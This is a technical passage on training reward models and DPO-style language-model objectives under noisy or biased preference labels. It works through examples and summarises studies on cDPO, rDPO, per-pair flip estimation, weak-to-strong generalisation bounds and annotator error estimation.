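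The same loss trains a reward model when u is the difference between the model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses. Chowdhury and colleagues note that other researchers had already trained reward models with the cDPO loss.

Here ε is a flip rate relative to a sampled Bradley-Terry choice, so it is neither η nor m.

### One pair under each loss

Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B 90% of the time, and recording errors flip 10% of their choices. The recorded share for A is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. With many labels for this pair, the model fits a different probability under each loss.

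| Loss | Calculation | Fitted probability for A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Recorded share | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| cDPO | 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 | 0.756 | 1.13 |
| rDPO | (0.82 − 0.1) / 0.8 | 0.90 | 2.20 |

The true gap is 2.20, so only rDPO recovers it. cDPO ends up further from it than plain training does, because smoothing the labels has the same average effect as flipping 10% of them again.

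Training with the noisy-label likelihood recovers the same preference probability as training with the clean loss. The model fits a probability q for which 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.82, so q = 0.9. Chowdhury and colleagues object that this likelihood is biased as well, and its value does differ from the clean loss, but the difference doesn't move the minimum. Christiano and colleagues' term for random answers works the same way, so a developer doesn't need rDPO to recover the true gap.

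These results also assume that labels average out, either because each pair has many of them or because the model has to generalise across similar pairs. Real datasets often have one label per pair, and a large model can fit each one separately. Under cDPO with ε = 0.1, the push on a pair stops once the gap reaches 2.20, whatever the true preference. Under the plain loss, the push fades as the gap grows. Under rDPO, it never falls below 0.125 at ε = 0.1 or below 2 at ε = 0.4, so a model that can memorise labels can lower the training loss indefinitely by widening each pair's gap in the direction of its recorded label. The rDPO loss is still unbiased for any fixed model, but that guarantee doesn't cover a model chosen to fit one particular set of labels.

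### When the order is enough and when the gap matters

All three losses rank A above B. In general, flips multiply the distance between the fitted probability and one half by 1 − 2ε under plain training and by (1 − 2ε)² under cDPO, but they don't move the probability to the other side of one half. If the developer only needs to pick the better of two directly compared responses, the correction adds nothing once there is enough data. Im and Li's theorem, for example, gives a guarantee about order that holds without any correction.

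The gap matters when its size determines how far the language model moves. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the trained model gives A 90% of the pair's combined probability under rDPO, 82% under the plain DPO loss and about 76% under cDPO. With β = 0.1, the odds in favour of A exceed 80,000 to 1 under all three losses, so the choice of loss hardly matters for this pair.

Label flips can also reverse a ranking when the model must combine several comparisons, because they shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. Suppose A is truly 4 points better than C, B is 1.9 better than D, and D is 1.9 better than C. B is then 3.8 better than C and slightly worse than A. Annotators compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C. If 10% of the labels are flipped, plain training puts A 2.05 above C. It puts B 1.36 above D and D 1.36 above C, so B is 2.72 above C and wrongly ranks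 above A. More labels for the same three comparisons won't fix this. cDPO also ranks B above A, putting A 1.44 above C and B 2.06 above C. With the right ε, rDPO recovers the true gaps of 4 and 3.8.

Lowering β can't undo this distortion, because it stretches every gap by the same factor.

### Entering the wrong rate

Take a pair for which annotators prefer the better response 70% of the time, and suppose there are no flips at all. The correct entry is ε = 0, which gives a fitted probability of 0.70 and a gap of 0.85. But 30% of the labels contradict the true order, and a developer who thinks ε means η will enter 0.3. rDPO then fits

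(0.7 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.6) = 1.

A probability of 1 requires an infinite reward gap, so training keeps widening the gap for as long as it runs. In DPO, this drives the probability of the rejected response towards zero relative to that of the chosen one, for any positive β.

The same thing happens for any pair if the developer enters the pair's own η, since (1 − η − η) / (1 − 2η) is always 1. Certainty is the right thing to fit if ε describes errors relative to the true order, because the "clean" label then always names the better response. But this setting removes all information about how much better one response is, which may not matter to a developer who wants only the order.

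Using an average η for the whole dataset does more damage to some pairs than to others. With ε = 0.3, a pair whose labels split 60–40 gets a fitted probability of 0.75, which raises its gap from 0.41 to 1.10. A pair that splits 90–10 gets a target of 1.5, which no probability can reach, so the loss has no lower limit.

The table shows how much the flip rate set in the loss matters for the earlier pair, which has a true preference of 0.9 and a real flip rate of 0.1.

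| Entered ε | rDPO fits | Reward gap under rDPO | cDPO fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.856 | 1.78 | 0.788 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.756 |
| 0.15 | 0.957 | 3.11 | 0.724 |
| 0.18 | 1 | Unbounded | 0.705 |
| 0.20 | No minimum | Unbounded | 0.692 |

Setting the flip rate too low leaves part of the noise uncorrected. Under rDPO, setting it too high is much worse, while cDPO only becomes more cautious. If the flip rate is uncertain, a low guess is safer.

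Published noise figures make it easy to make this mistake. *ROPO* (2024), a paper on training language models with noisy preferences, cites noise levels of 20–40% but counts ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones. When annotators split 70–30 on a close pair, the preference is ambiguous, but there may be no flipped labels.

To set the flip rate ε from a known η, one must first remove the errors that the Bradley-Terry model already accounts for. If c is the average probability that a sampled choice contradicts the true order, the earlier conversion formula gives ε = (η − c) / (1 − 2c). However, c depends on the utility gaps, which are unobserved.

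Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known ε in their theory and suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, they tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and 0.1 gave the highest accuracy on test pairs. This value is better understood as a training setting that worked than as evidence that the flip rate is 10%. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, which ε barely affects in the ideal case, and the test labels also contain annotator errors.

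### The cost in data

Even with the right ε, the correction increases the variance of the loss. The random flip gives the rDPO loss for a pair a variance of ε(1 − ε)u² / (1 − 2ε)², which is 0.14u² at ε = 0.1 and 6u² at ε = 0.4. This variance grows without limit as ε approaches one half. Chowdhury and colleagues describe it as bounded, but they calculate it without the denominator.

Their main theorem turns this into an error bound. It is simplest for a log-linear policy, which amounts to training only the last layer of a language model. Let θ* be the parameters of the best policy, d their number and n the number of pairs. If the sampled pairs cover every direction in feature space, then with high probability the error in the learned parameters is at most of order

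(1 / (γβ(1 − 2ε))) × √(d / n).

The error is measured along the directions in which the sampled responses differ, and γ measures how informative the least informative comparison can be. For the policy's true reward, the shortfall from the best policy is at most of order

(√κ / (γβ(1 − 2ε))) × √(d / n).

The best policy here is the one that best trades off reward against distance from the starting model. κ compares how widely a policy's responses can vary in feature space with how widely the starting model's do. It is finite only if the starting model's responses vary in every direction, which is the coverage assumption. If the sample misses some directions, the bound gains a term of order √κ × (d/n)^(1/4), which doesn't depend on ε and shrinks much more slowly as n grows.

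Random flips multiply the main error by 1 / (1 − 2ε), as in Weng and colleagues' bound, so compensating for them requires 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs.

| Flip rate ε | Error multiplied by | Pairs needed to match 10,000 unflipped ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | about 15,600 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 40,000 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 250,000 |

These ratios are more useful than the bound, because the number of pairs in the bound contains a factor of 1/γ². If β times the largest allowed log-score is 1, γ is about 0.018 and this factor is about 3,200.

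For a full neural network, the theorem includes an error term that doesn't vanish as n grows. The sample requirements in the table are therefore a rough guide for real language models, and they apply only to random flips at a known rate.

### The 2024 IMDb test

To test rDPO with a known flip rate, Chowdhury and colleagues trained gpt2-large, a small model even at the time, to write positive film reviews. They used the first 20 tokens of IMDb reviews as prompts and generated four continuations of each, which gave six pairs per prompt. A sentiment classifier served as the utility oracle. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, always labelled the higher-scoring review as the winner, and then flipped each label with probability 0.4. They used 10,000 of the 12,000 pairs for training.

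The clean labels here follow the true order exactly, so ε equals η, unlike in the theory. Training ran for 1,000 steps with 16 pairs per step. The table gives the classifier's mean score for newly generated reviews. IPO and SLiC are alternatives to DPO that use a squared loss and a hinge loss, respectively.

| Steps | DPO, clean labels | DPO | cDPO | IPO | SLiC | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
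| 200 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 600 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

They also trained separate reward models on the noisy pairs for 1,000 steps and then optimised the language model with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

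| Reward model's loss | Mean score after PPO |
|---|---|
| Plain, clean labels | 0.99 |
| Plain | 0.78 |
| cDPO loss | 0.87 |
| rDPO loss | 0.94 |

The standard deviations are close to what we would expect if almost every review scored near 0 or 1, so a mean of 0.88 corresponds to roughly 88% positive reviews.

rDPO clearly won, but the test suited it. With 60% of labels correct, plain DPO aims for a gap of 0.41 on each pair and cDPO for only 0.08, while rDPO aims for an unlimited one. The score rewards positive reviews and doesn't penalise drift from the starting model, so larger gaps can only help. A smaller β might have given plain DPO some of the same benefit. This doesn't explain the reward-model results, where the cDPO loss beat the plain one.

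The test on the Anthropic dialogues was less artificial because it used no added flips. With GPT-4 as judge, Llama-2-7B's improvement in win rate over its starting point was 45.8% with DPO, 39.2% with cDPO and 51.2% with rDPO, using ε = 0.1 for both corrections. With a Llama model as judge, the figures for gpt2-large were 22.2%, 18.3% and 24.3%.

### A flip rate for each pair

One known rate for the whole dataset is a strong assumption, and newer methods replace it in different ways. In December 2025, Xu and colleagues put their separate flip rate for each pair into the noisy-label likelihood:

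loss = −log((1 − εₓ)q + εₓ(1 − q)),

where q is the model's probability for the recorded label on pair x. Noise is still the reversal of a sampled choice. Training alternates between the language model and the logistic regression that predicts εₓ, after a warm-up for the latter.

Under this loss, a label has little effect on training if the model gives it a very low probability. If q = 0.01 and the flip rate is 0.1, the push towards the recorded label is 0.07, compared with 0.99 for plain DPO and 1.12 for rDPO. This limits the damage from flipped labels, but correct labels also do little to fix a model that is confidently wrong.

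Xu and colleagues prove that, given the correct flip probabilities, training on flipped data has the same optimum as training on clean data. They also prove that the estimated flip model converges quickly if the language model already predicts the clean preferences correctly. Each result assumes that one of the two models is already correct, so together they don't guarantee that the alternating procedure succeeds.

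In the experiments, a logistic model with random initial weights gave each training pair a flip score, and the researchers reversed every pair that scored above a threshold. They adjusted the model to flip 10–40% of pairs. The table shows test accuracy for Pythia-1B, a small language model, on UltraFeedback and on HH_Golden, where the chosen and rejected responses are much easier to tell apart.

| Method | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% | HH_Golden, no flips | HH_Golden, 40% |
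|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 51.9% | 98.9% | 58.6% |
| cDPO | 67.2% | 53.9% | 99.2% | 60.9% |
| rDPO | 70.1% | 47.7% | 96.8% | 56.8% |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 73.1% | 70.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

When 40% of the UltraFeedback training labels were flipped, Llama-3.1-8B scored 78.9% with the new method and 65.0% with DPO. No flips were added to the test labels, so these scores measure agreement with the original labels, including any mistakes already in them.

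The results show that a single rate can fail badly when flips depend on the pair. They are less informative about human annotators, because the flips came from the same kind of model that the method fits. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving their method only the length features, but it could still detect much of the pattern.

### Leaving out labels that don't fit their neighbours

A reward model can also ignore suspicious labels without a flip probability for each one. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) proposed a method based on optimal transport, the mathematics of matching two collections with the smallest total penalty.

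The data consist of single responses with a score or a good/bad label, not pairs. Noise is the probability that a response's recorded label differs from its true one. The method matches each recorded label with one of the model's predictions. A match has a higher penalty if the label and the prediction disagree, or if they belong to responses with different meanings, as measured by fixed embeddings. Suppose nine of ten similar responses are labeled "good" and the tenth is labeled "bad", while the model predicts "good" for all ten. Every possible match for the "bad" label then has a high penalty. If the method needs to match only 90% of the data, it leaves that label out, and the model trains on the rest.

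The developer still has to choose the share of labels to keep. Pan and colleagues set it to one minus an estimated noise rate for the dataset. Such estimates for public datasets range from under 2% to nearly 50%. The method therefore still uses a global rate, but only to decide how many labels to drop.

Their theorem bounds the model's clean loss on the retained examples by the matching cost plus a term for the label errors that remain among them. It doesn't bound the loss on the discarded examples, which may include unusual but correct labels. The proof also needs a bounded, symmetric loss, but the experiments use binary cross-entropy, which is neither.

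With 20% of training labels flipped, the method reduced the mean squared error on unmodified test labels from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best competing methods reached 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062, so methods without optimal transport achieved most of the gain. Although the theory allows a different error rate for every response, the reported noise settings use one rate for good labels and one for bad labels.

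Pan and colleagues also used the reward models to train language models, and a separate model judged the safety of their answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 0.727 to 0.745.

### Reversing or neutralising individual labels

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, August 2026) does not use a noise rate. It defines noise through three possible states of a recorded label: clean, flipped or tie. A tie means that the pair gives too little evidence for either direction.

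During training, the method computes a score z for each pair by subtracting a running average from the language model's reward gap and dividing by a running standard deviation. A high z adds weight to the clean state, a low z adds weight to the flipped state, and a z near zero favours a tie. The loss then mixes ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and a term that shrinks the gap. With equal starting weights and all temperatures set to 1, a pair with z = −2 gets a flip weight of 0.96. At z = 0 the three weights are equal, and the method falls back on ordinary DPO because there is no confident correction to make.

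Since z is relative to the average, it can suggest a flip even if the model agrees with the label. If the average gap is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with a gap of 0.5 has z = −1.5, although the model gives its label a probability of 62%. The weights rise with the amount of noise, but they shouldn't be used to estimate it. When Cho and colleagues corrupted 5% of the labels, the total flip weight was 26.5%, and at 30% it was 47%. Natural errors may explain part of the excess. Cho and colleagues warn that the weights aren't calibrated probabilities, and they offer no theoretical guarantee.

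Across 57 combinations of dataset, language model and benchmark, the method won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, and the next-best method, which the paper calls rDPO, won 55.5%. The paper credits rDPO to Park and colleagues, not Chowdhury and colleagues, so it may not be the unbiased loss derived above. In one test with 30% injected flips, the new method won 61.9% of comparisons with DPO trained on the original labels, but the test had only 80 prompts.

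A separate reward model judged most of the comparisons behind these win rates, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged a smaller set, with similar results, so the win rates don't measure agreement with clean labels. The injected flips allow a direct check of the flip weights. With 20% of labels corrupted, a randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen unflipped one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method can therefore find many reversed labels, but it relies on the reward gap of the model being trained. If that model has already learned an annotator's mistake, the reward gap will agree with the wrong label, and the method will treat the label as clean.

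## When annotators' errors follow a pattern the model can learn

Because a reward model can learn predictable mistakes but not random ones, two annotators with the same error rate can produce very different models.

### Two annotators who are wrong on a quarter of pairs

Suppose one response is clearly better in half of all pairs, and the two are close in quality in the other half. A random annotator gets each pair wrong with probability 0.25, independently each time. A length annotator is always right on the clear pairs and always picks the longer response on the close ones. If the longer response is the worse one in half of the close pairs, the length annotator is also wrong on 25% of all pairs.

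Suppose we now train a flexible reward model on each annotator's labels, with enough data that it predicts new labels as well as any model could.

| Annotator | η | m | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Length | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The best prediction of the random annotator's label is the true order on every pair. But a model can predict every one of the length annotator's labels by learning that annotator's rule, and it then repeats all of the annotator's mistakes while still satisfying the order-consistency premise.

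Real annotators probably make both systematic and random errors. Suppose an annotator follows a rule that is wrong on a share s of pairs, and random slips then reverse a share f of the labels. The error rate is η = s + f − 2sf. A model that learns the rule disagrees with the labels at rate m = f and with the true utility at rate e = s. For example, if s = 0.10 and f = 0.1875, then η = 0.25. The developer would measure m ≈ 0.19, which is the rate of slips and does not depend on how often the rule is wrong.

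A reward model can't reproduce every rule an annotator might follow, because it gives each response a single score. Suppose the length annotator treats any two responses within 1 point of quality as close. Response A has quality 0 and 300 words, B has 0.6 and 200 words, and C has 1.2 and 100 words. The annotator prefers A to B and B to C for their length, but C to A for its quality. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The table therefore assumes that quality falls into separate levels and that close responses share a level, so a single score can rank responses by level, then by length within each level.

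Mistakes on close pairs lose little utility at first, but optimisation can make the loss large. Suppose the model gives 10 points for each level and 1 point for every 100 words. These scores reproduce all the labels if training responses always differ by less than 1,000 words. A language model trained against these scores could then add 1,500 words to a response so that it scores higher than a better one from the level above.

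### The 2023 experiment with equal error rates

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study of whether weak supervisors can train stronger models. They trained small language models on correct labels, used them to label new examples, and fine-tuned larger models from the GPT-4 family on those labels. They then measured how far the larger model, called the student, closed the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model 90%, and the student 75%, the student has closed half the gap.

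In one experiment, they compared six sets of labels with the same error rate. One set contained the weak model's own mistakes. For the others, they started with correct labels and reversed enough of them to match the weak model's accuracy, choosing:

- random examples;
- the examples with the longest prompts;
- the examples with the shortest prompts;
- the examples on which a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident;
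- the examples on which that strong model was most confidently correct.

Burns and colleagues plotted the results for each dataset and concluded that generalisation can "vary wildly" with the structure of the errors. With the weak model's mistakes, the student often generalised well early in training and then began to copy them. It overfitted much faster when the errors were on the longest prompts. With random errors, it often kept improving throughout training.

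They also ran a simpler experiment that let them control whether the student could copy the errors. They trained linear classifiers on a larger model's internal features for a set of science questions. The weak supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its predictions exactly. The student improved little on the supervisor and agreed with the supervisor's labels far more often than those labels were correct. When the errors were instead random flips at the same rate, the student became much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

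Finally, they took a supervisor that used 300 features and added random flips to its labels. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, so in the notation above, training removed f and left s.

To make copying as easy as possible, Burns and colleagues added the weak model's answer to each prompt. The student then recovered 0.2% of the performance gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks.

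These results are now old, and most of the tasks were classification benchmarks rather than preference comparisons. Burns and colleagues also warned that their strong models were not very good at imitating weak ones, and that more capable models might copy human errors more easily.

### Patterned errors are not always worse

Later experiments show that patterned errors can do more or less damage than random ones. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) trained simulated robots from comparisons of the robots' movements. They used a scripted teacher that always preferred the movement with the higher true reward, then reversed a fixed share of its labels, so the flip rate equals η. The table shows the average final reward over five runs with 30% of labels reversed.

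| Which labels are wrong | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs of similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs that differ greatly in joint torque | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs that the reward model scores most similarly | 498 | 182 | 195 |

All three error patterns did less harm than random errors for the Walker robot and more harm for the other two robots. Results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations from about 70 to 230. The training method included a filter designed for random flips, so the comparison partly tests how well that filter handles other errors. Methods without a filter often did better.

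Li and colleagues also used vision-language models as teachers. On a pole-balancing task, the smallest model got 45.8% of comparisons wrong, but the robot trained on its labels reached a reward of −201, compared with −2,237 for random errors at the same rate. Most of the mistakes were on pairs of similar images, where a wrong order does little harm. A larger model got 7% wrong, but its labels led to a reward of −158, compared with −22 for random errors. The larger models had only one run each, so that difference may be due to chance.

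A systematic error may also leave the order of responses mostly intact. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences. A systematic shift in the grades barely changed the models' benchmark scores, whereas accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 65.5% when a quarter of the labels were replaced with random ones to 62.9% when half were. Presumably the shift mostly changed how strongly a response was preferred, rather than which one was preferred.

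The result depends on the student as well as the labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured the overlap between models' mistakes and found that a student gained more from a weak supervisor when the two had complementary knowledge. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studied misleading correlations that arise when one group is rare in the data, and improved students by retraining them on the examples they were most confident about.

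### When disagreement with the labels is good news

If a student can't reproduce its teacher's mistakes, its disagreement with the teacher can show how much it has improved. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved this for models that predict numbers. Let d(f, g) be the average squared difference between the predictions of f and g. Under the conditions below,

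d(student, truth) ≤ d(teacher, truth) − d(student, teacher).

The theorem has three conditions:

- Convexity: if the student can learn two functions, it can also learn any weighted average of them. This holds when training adjusts only a linear output layer.
- Realisability: the true function is among those the student can learn.
- Exact fit: the student learns the available function closest to the teacher's, over the whole population of examples.

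The proof asks what would happen if the student moved a fraction t of the way towards the truth. By convexity and realisability, the result is another function it could have learned. The squared distance from this function to the teacher is

d(student, teacher) + 2tc + t² d(student, truth),

where c is the average of (student − teacher) × (truth − student). If c were negative, a small enough t would bring the student closer to the teacher, but the student is already as close as possible. So c is at least zero. At t = 1, the expression equals d(teacher, truth), and dropping 2c gives the theorem.

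Disagreement is evidence of accuracy here because the student could fit a perfect teacher exactly, so anything it can't fit must be the teacher's error. Suppose the true score of a response is its quality q, but the teacher gives it q + 0.5ℓ + 0.5w, where ℓ measures length and w is some other quirk. If the three features are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance one, the teacher's squared error is 0.5. A linear student's error depends on which features it can use.

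| Features available to the student | Disagreement with teacher | Student's true error |
|---|---|---|
| q | 0.5 | 0 |
| q and ℓ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| q, ℓ and w | 0 | 0.5 |

A student that can measure length inherits the whole of the teacher's length bias.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) extends this analysis to several teachers and to students that can't represent the truth. In one of its examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

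Another of their examples shows why realisability matters. Let u, z and v be independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let the student use only u and z. The teacher's score is 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z, and the disagreement between them is 1. If the truth is −0.5u − v, the teacher's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25. If the truth is 0.5u + v, the teacher's error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, because the v term that the student drops now matches the truth. The teacher's and student's scores are the same in both cases, so data without true labels can't distinguish them.

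Charikar and colleagues also give a version of the theorem for finite samples and students that can only approximate the truth. It adds error terms, including one of order √ε, where ε is the squared distance between the truth and the best function the student could learn, not an error rate. With ε = 0.01, that term is about 0.1 before constants, enough to cancel a predicted gain of the same size.

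### Squared error and wrong orders

The worst-case bound e ≤ m + η adds the model's disagreement with the annotator, while the theorem from Charikar and colleagues subtracts it. The two results are compatible because the bound holds for any model, and the theorem holds only for the best fit from a suitable class. But the theorem is about squared error, which a model can reduce while putting more pairs in the wrong order.

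In an example with ten pairs, +1 marks a correct order and −1 a wrong one, so the truth is +1 on every pair. The annotators get pairs 1 to 3 wrong. The student can learn any weighted average of the truth and a rival function, which is −1 on pairs 1 to 5 and +1 on the rest. The set of these averages is convex and contains the truth. The best fit to the labels gives the rival a weight of 0.6, so the student's value is −0.2 on pairs 1 to 5 and +1 on the others.

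The student's squared error is 0.72, which is the annotators' squared error of 1.2 minus a disagreement of 0.48, as the theorem predicts. But the student orders five pairs wrongly, and the annotators only three. Here m is 0.2, η is 0.3 and e is 0.5, which is the worst case the bound allows.

### Beyond squared loss

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the theorem to Bregman divergences, a family of distance-like measures for which a similar geometric argument works. For models that predict probabilities, it gives

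CE(truth, student) ≤ CE(truth, teacher) − KL(student, teacher),

up to an error that can be made as small as desired. CE is the cross-entropy loss and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, both averaged over examples.

The result requires the student to minimise KL(student, teacher), whereas ordinary training minimises KL(label, student). The reversed divergence is infinite if the label is exactly 0 or 1 and the student is less than certain, so the teacher must give probabilities rather than a single recorded choice. The truth must also be a probability strictly between 0 and 1, so for preference data it would be the Bradley-Terry probability rather than the true order O.

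Convexity is also a problem, because averaging the probabilities of two logistic models doesn't usually give another logistic model. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of k logistic output layers, which adds an error that shrinks to zero as k grows. In their experiments, the predicted gain was close to the actual gain with k = 100.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) does not require convexity or realisability, but its bound has an extra term that must be small for the student to beat the teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns that too much training makes the student overfit the weak labels, as Burns and colleagues had observed.

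### Correcting a biased teacher with a few human labels

A developer who has some trusted labels can estimate a teacher's bias directly. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, combine a small set of human labels with a large set from an AI teacher, which also labels the human-labelled examples. Each training step uses a weighted sum of three average gradients:

a × (human labels) + b × (teacher labels, large set) + (1 − a − b) × (teacher labels, small set).

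If the teacher's labels shift the expected gradient by an amount B, this sum has a bias of (1 − a)B. Setting a = 1 removes the bias but leaves more random error from the small human sample. With unlimited teacher labels, the best compromise is

a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where n is the number of human labels and S is the part of the human gradient's variance that the teacher's gradient can't predict. Suppose S = 1 and n = 50. A small bias of B = 0.1 gives a = 0.33, and a bias of 0.5 gives a = 0.93. With 5,000 human labels, a is 0.98 even for the small bias. The method adjusts a and b during training because B and S are unknown.

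Frankel and colleagues first tested this in a simulation with a known linear reward. Human labels contained random noise, while the teacher always followed a distorted reward, whose weights were the true weights plus μ times a fixed direction. A teacher with μ = 0.5 gets about 15% of pairs wrong if the true weights have length 1, the distortion is at right angles to them, and the features are spread evenly in all directions. Training on more labels from this teacher would only make the model reproduce the distortion more precisely.

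With 50 human labels and 5,000 teacher labels, the method almost matched training on the teacher's labels alone when μ was at most 0.4. Its accuracy fell gradually as the bias grew. Because the simulation has a known reward, this accuracy is 1 − e.

They then trained reward models on real preference data. In the main test, the teacher's labels were the recorded human preferences, with some flipped at random. With 20% of labels flipped and human labels for 1% of the data, the method reached 77% accuracy, compared with 70% for the next-best method and 64% for human labels alone. Random flips bias the gradient, which is why they shrink the fitted reward gaps, but Frankel and colleagues call this teacher unbiased because its errors are symmetric.

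Another test used other reward models as teachers, with human labels for 5% of the data. Training on the human labels alone gave 66% accuracy.

| Teacher | Agreement with human labels | Accuracy, all labels pooled | Accuracy, ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 71% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 68% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 64% | 73% |
| Untrained output layer | 50% | 55% | 71% |

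The teacher with 74% agreement produced a better result than the one with 82%, and the best overall, so agreement alone didn't determine how useful a teacher was. Frankel and colleagues attribute the puzzling result in the last row to the method shifting weight back to the human labels when the teacher is poor. That could explain an accuracy of 66%, but not an improvement to 71%.

These experiments show that a few trusted labels can limit the damage from a teacher's bias, but they don't show how to find a bias in the trusted labels. With real data, B measures how the teacher differs from the human annotators, and the accuracy is 1 − m. If the teacher and the annotators share a preference for long answers, the method won't remove it.

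### A bias that annotators share

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest one way many annotators could come to share a bias. People who label distressing material for long periods might begin to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. This remains a hypothesis because the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and nobody has shown that such strain changed the preference labels used to train a particular model.

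In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's model, if a share f of labels comes from annotators in this state, and the state raises the probability of choosing the validating response by δ, the overall probability rises by fδ. With their illustrative values of f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a 50–50 choice becomes 53–47, and the fitted reward gap rises from zero to 0.12. In the idealised solution for reinforcement learning, an optimisation strength of 10 would then multiply the odds of the validating response by 3.3.

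Such a bias may not change η. Suppose annotators normally choose the worse response 30% of the time, and the validating response is the better one in half of the pairs. A three-point shift towards the validating response lowers the error rate to 27% in that half and raises it to 33% in the other. The average is still 30%, but the reward model learns to favour validation.

More annotators won't remove the shift, and they may add less information if their labels are correlated. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation between labels within a group is 0.1, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent annotators. The correlation makes the size of the shift harder to estimate but doesn't change its average. The actual correlation for preference labels is unknown.

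Held-out labels from the same annotators can't reveal the problem, because they contain the same bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for the bias's effects in the trained model. Their audit would use 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. It would measure, for example, how soon a response validates the user's feelings and how often it does so compared with offering advice. If their hypothesis is right, the pattern should be stronger on distressing prompts than on neutral ones.

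They plan a pilot on three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available language model. The pilot could show whether the measurements are reliable and whether the pattern changes during training, but not whether annotators' distress caused it. A developer might instead have designed the model to be warm, or the pattern might come from other training data. To test the cause, researchers would need records of what each annotator had seen and chosen over time, or a controlled experiment that compares choices under neutral and stressful conditions.

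## Estimating annotator error and reporting a model's accuracy

A developer needs the annotator error rate η to convert a reward model's measured accuracy into agreement with the true order. Researchers estimate η by comparing annotators' labels with a stand-in for the true order. This measures how often annotators disagree with the stand-in, and that rate may be far from η.

### Stand-ins for the true order

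| Stand-in | What the rate compares | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Annotator's label and expert's label | Experts make mistakes too, perhaps the same ones |
| Majority of annotators | One label and the most common label | The majority repeats any mistake that most people make |
| Second annotator | Two labels of equal standing | Either one may be wrong |
| Stronger reward model | Label and that model's order | The rate is m for that model |
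| Known environment reward | Label and a programmed score | People may judge something that the score leaves out |

Suppose annotators disagree with an expert on 20% of pairs, and the expert is wrong on 5%. If the annotators' mistakes are independent of the expert's, the fresh-noise formula gives η = (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.9, or about 0.17. Without that assumption, η could be from 0.15 to 0.25.

A majority vote is an imperfect reference for estimating annotator error. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared single crowdworkers with the majority vote of three others and found 66% agreement. The 34% disagreement overstates η because the majority is sometimes wrong too. If every annotator has the same error rate on every pair and errs independently, an η of 0.26 produces this result, and the majority is wrong on about 17% of pairs. The majority should also exclude the annotator being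 compared, because under the same assumptions people would agree 81% of the time with a majority of three that included them.

These crowdworkers weren't a random sample either. Dubois and colleagues kept the 16 of 34 candidates who agreed with the researchers' own labels more than 70% of the time. This may remove careless people, but it also favours people who share the researchers' tastes.

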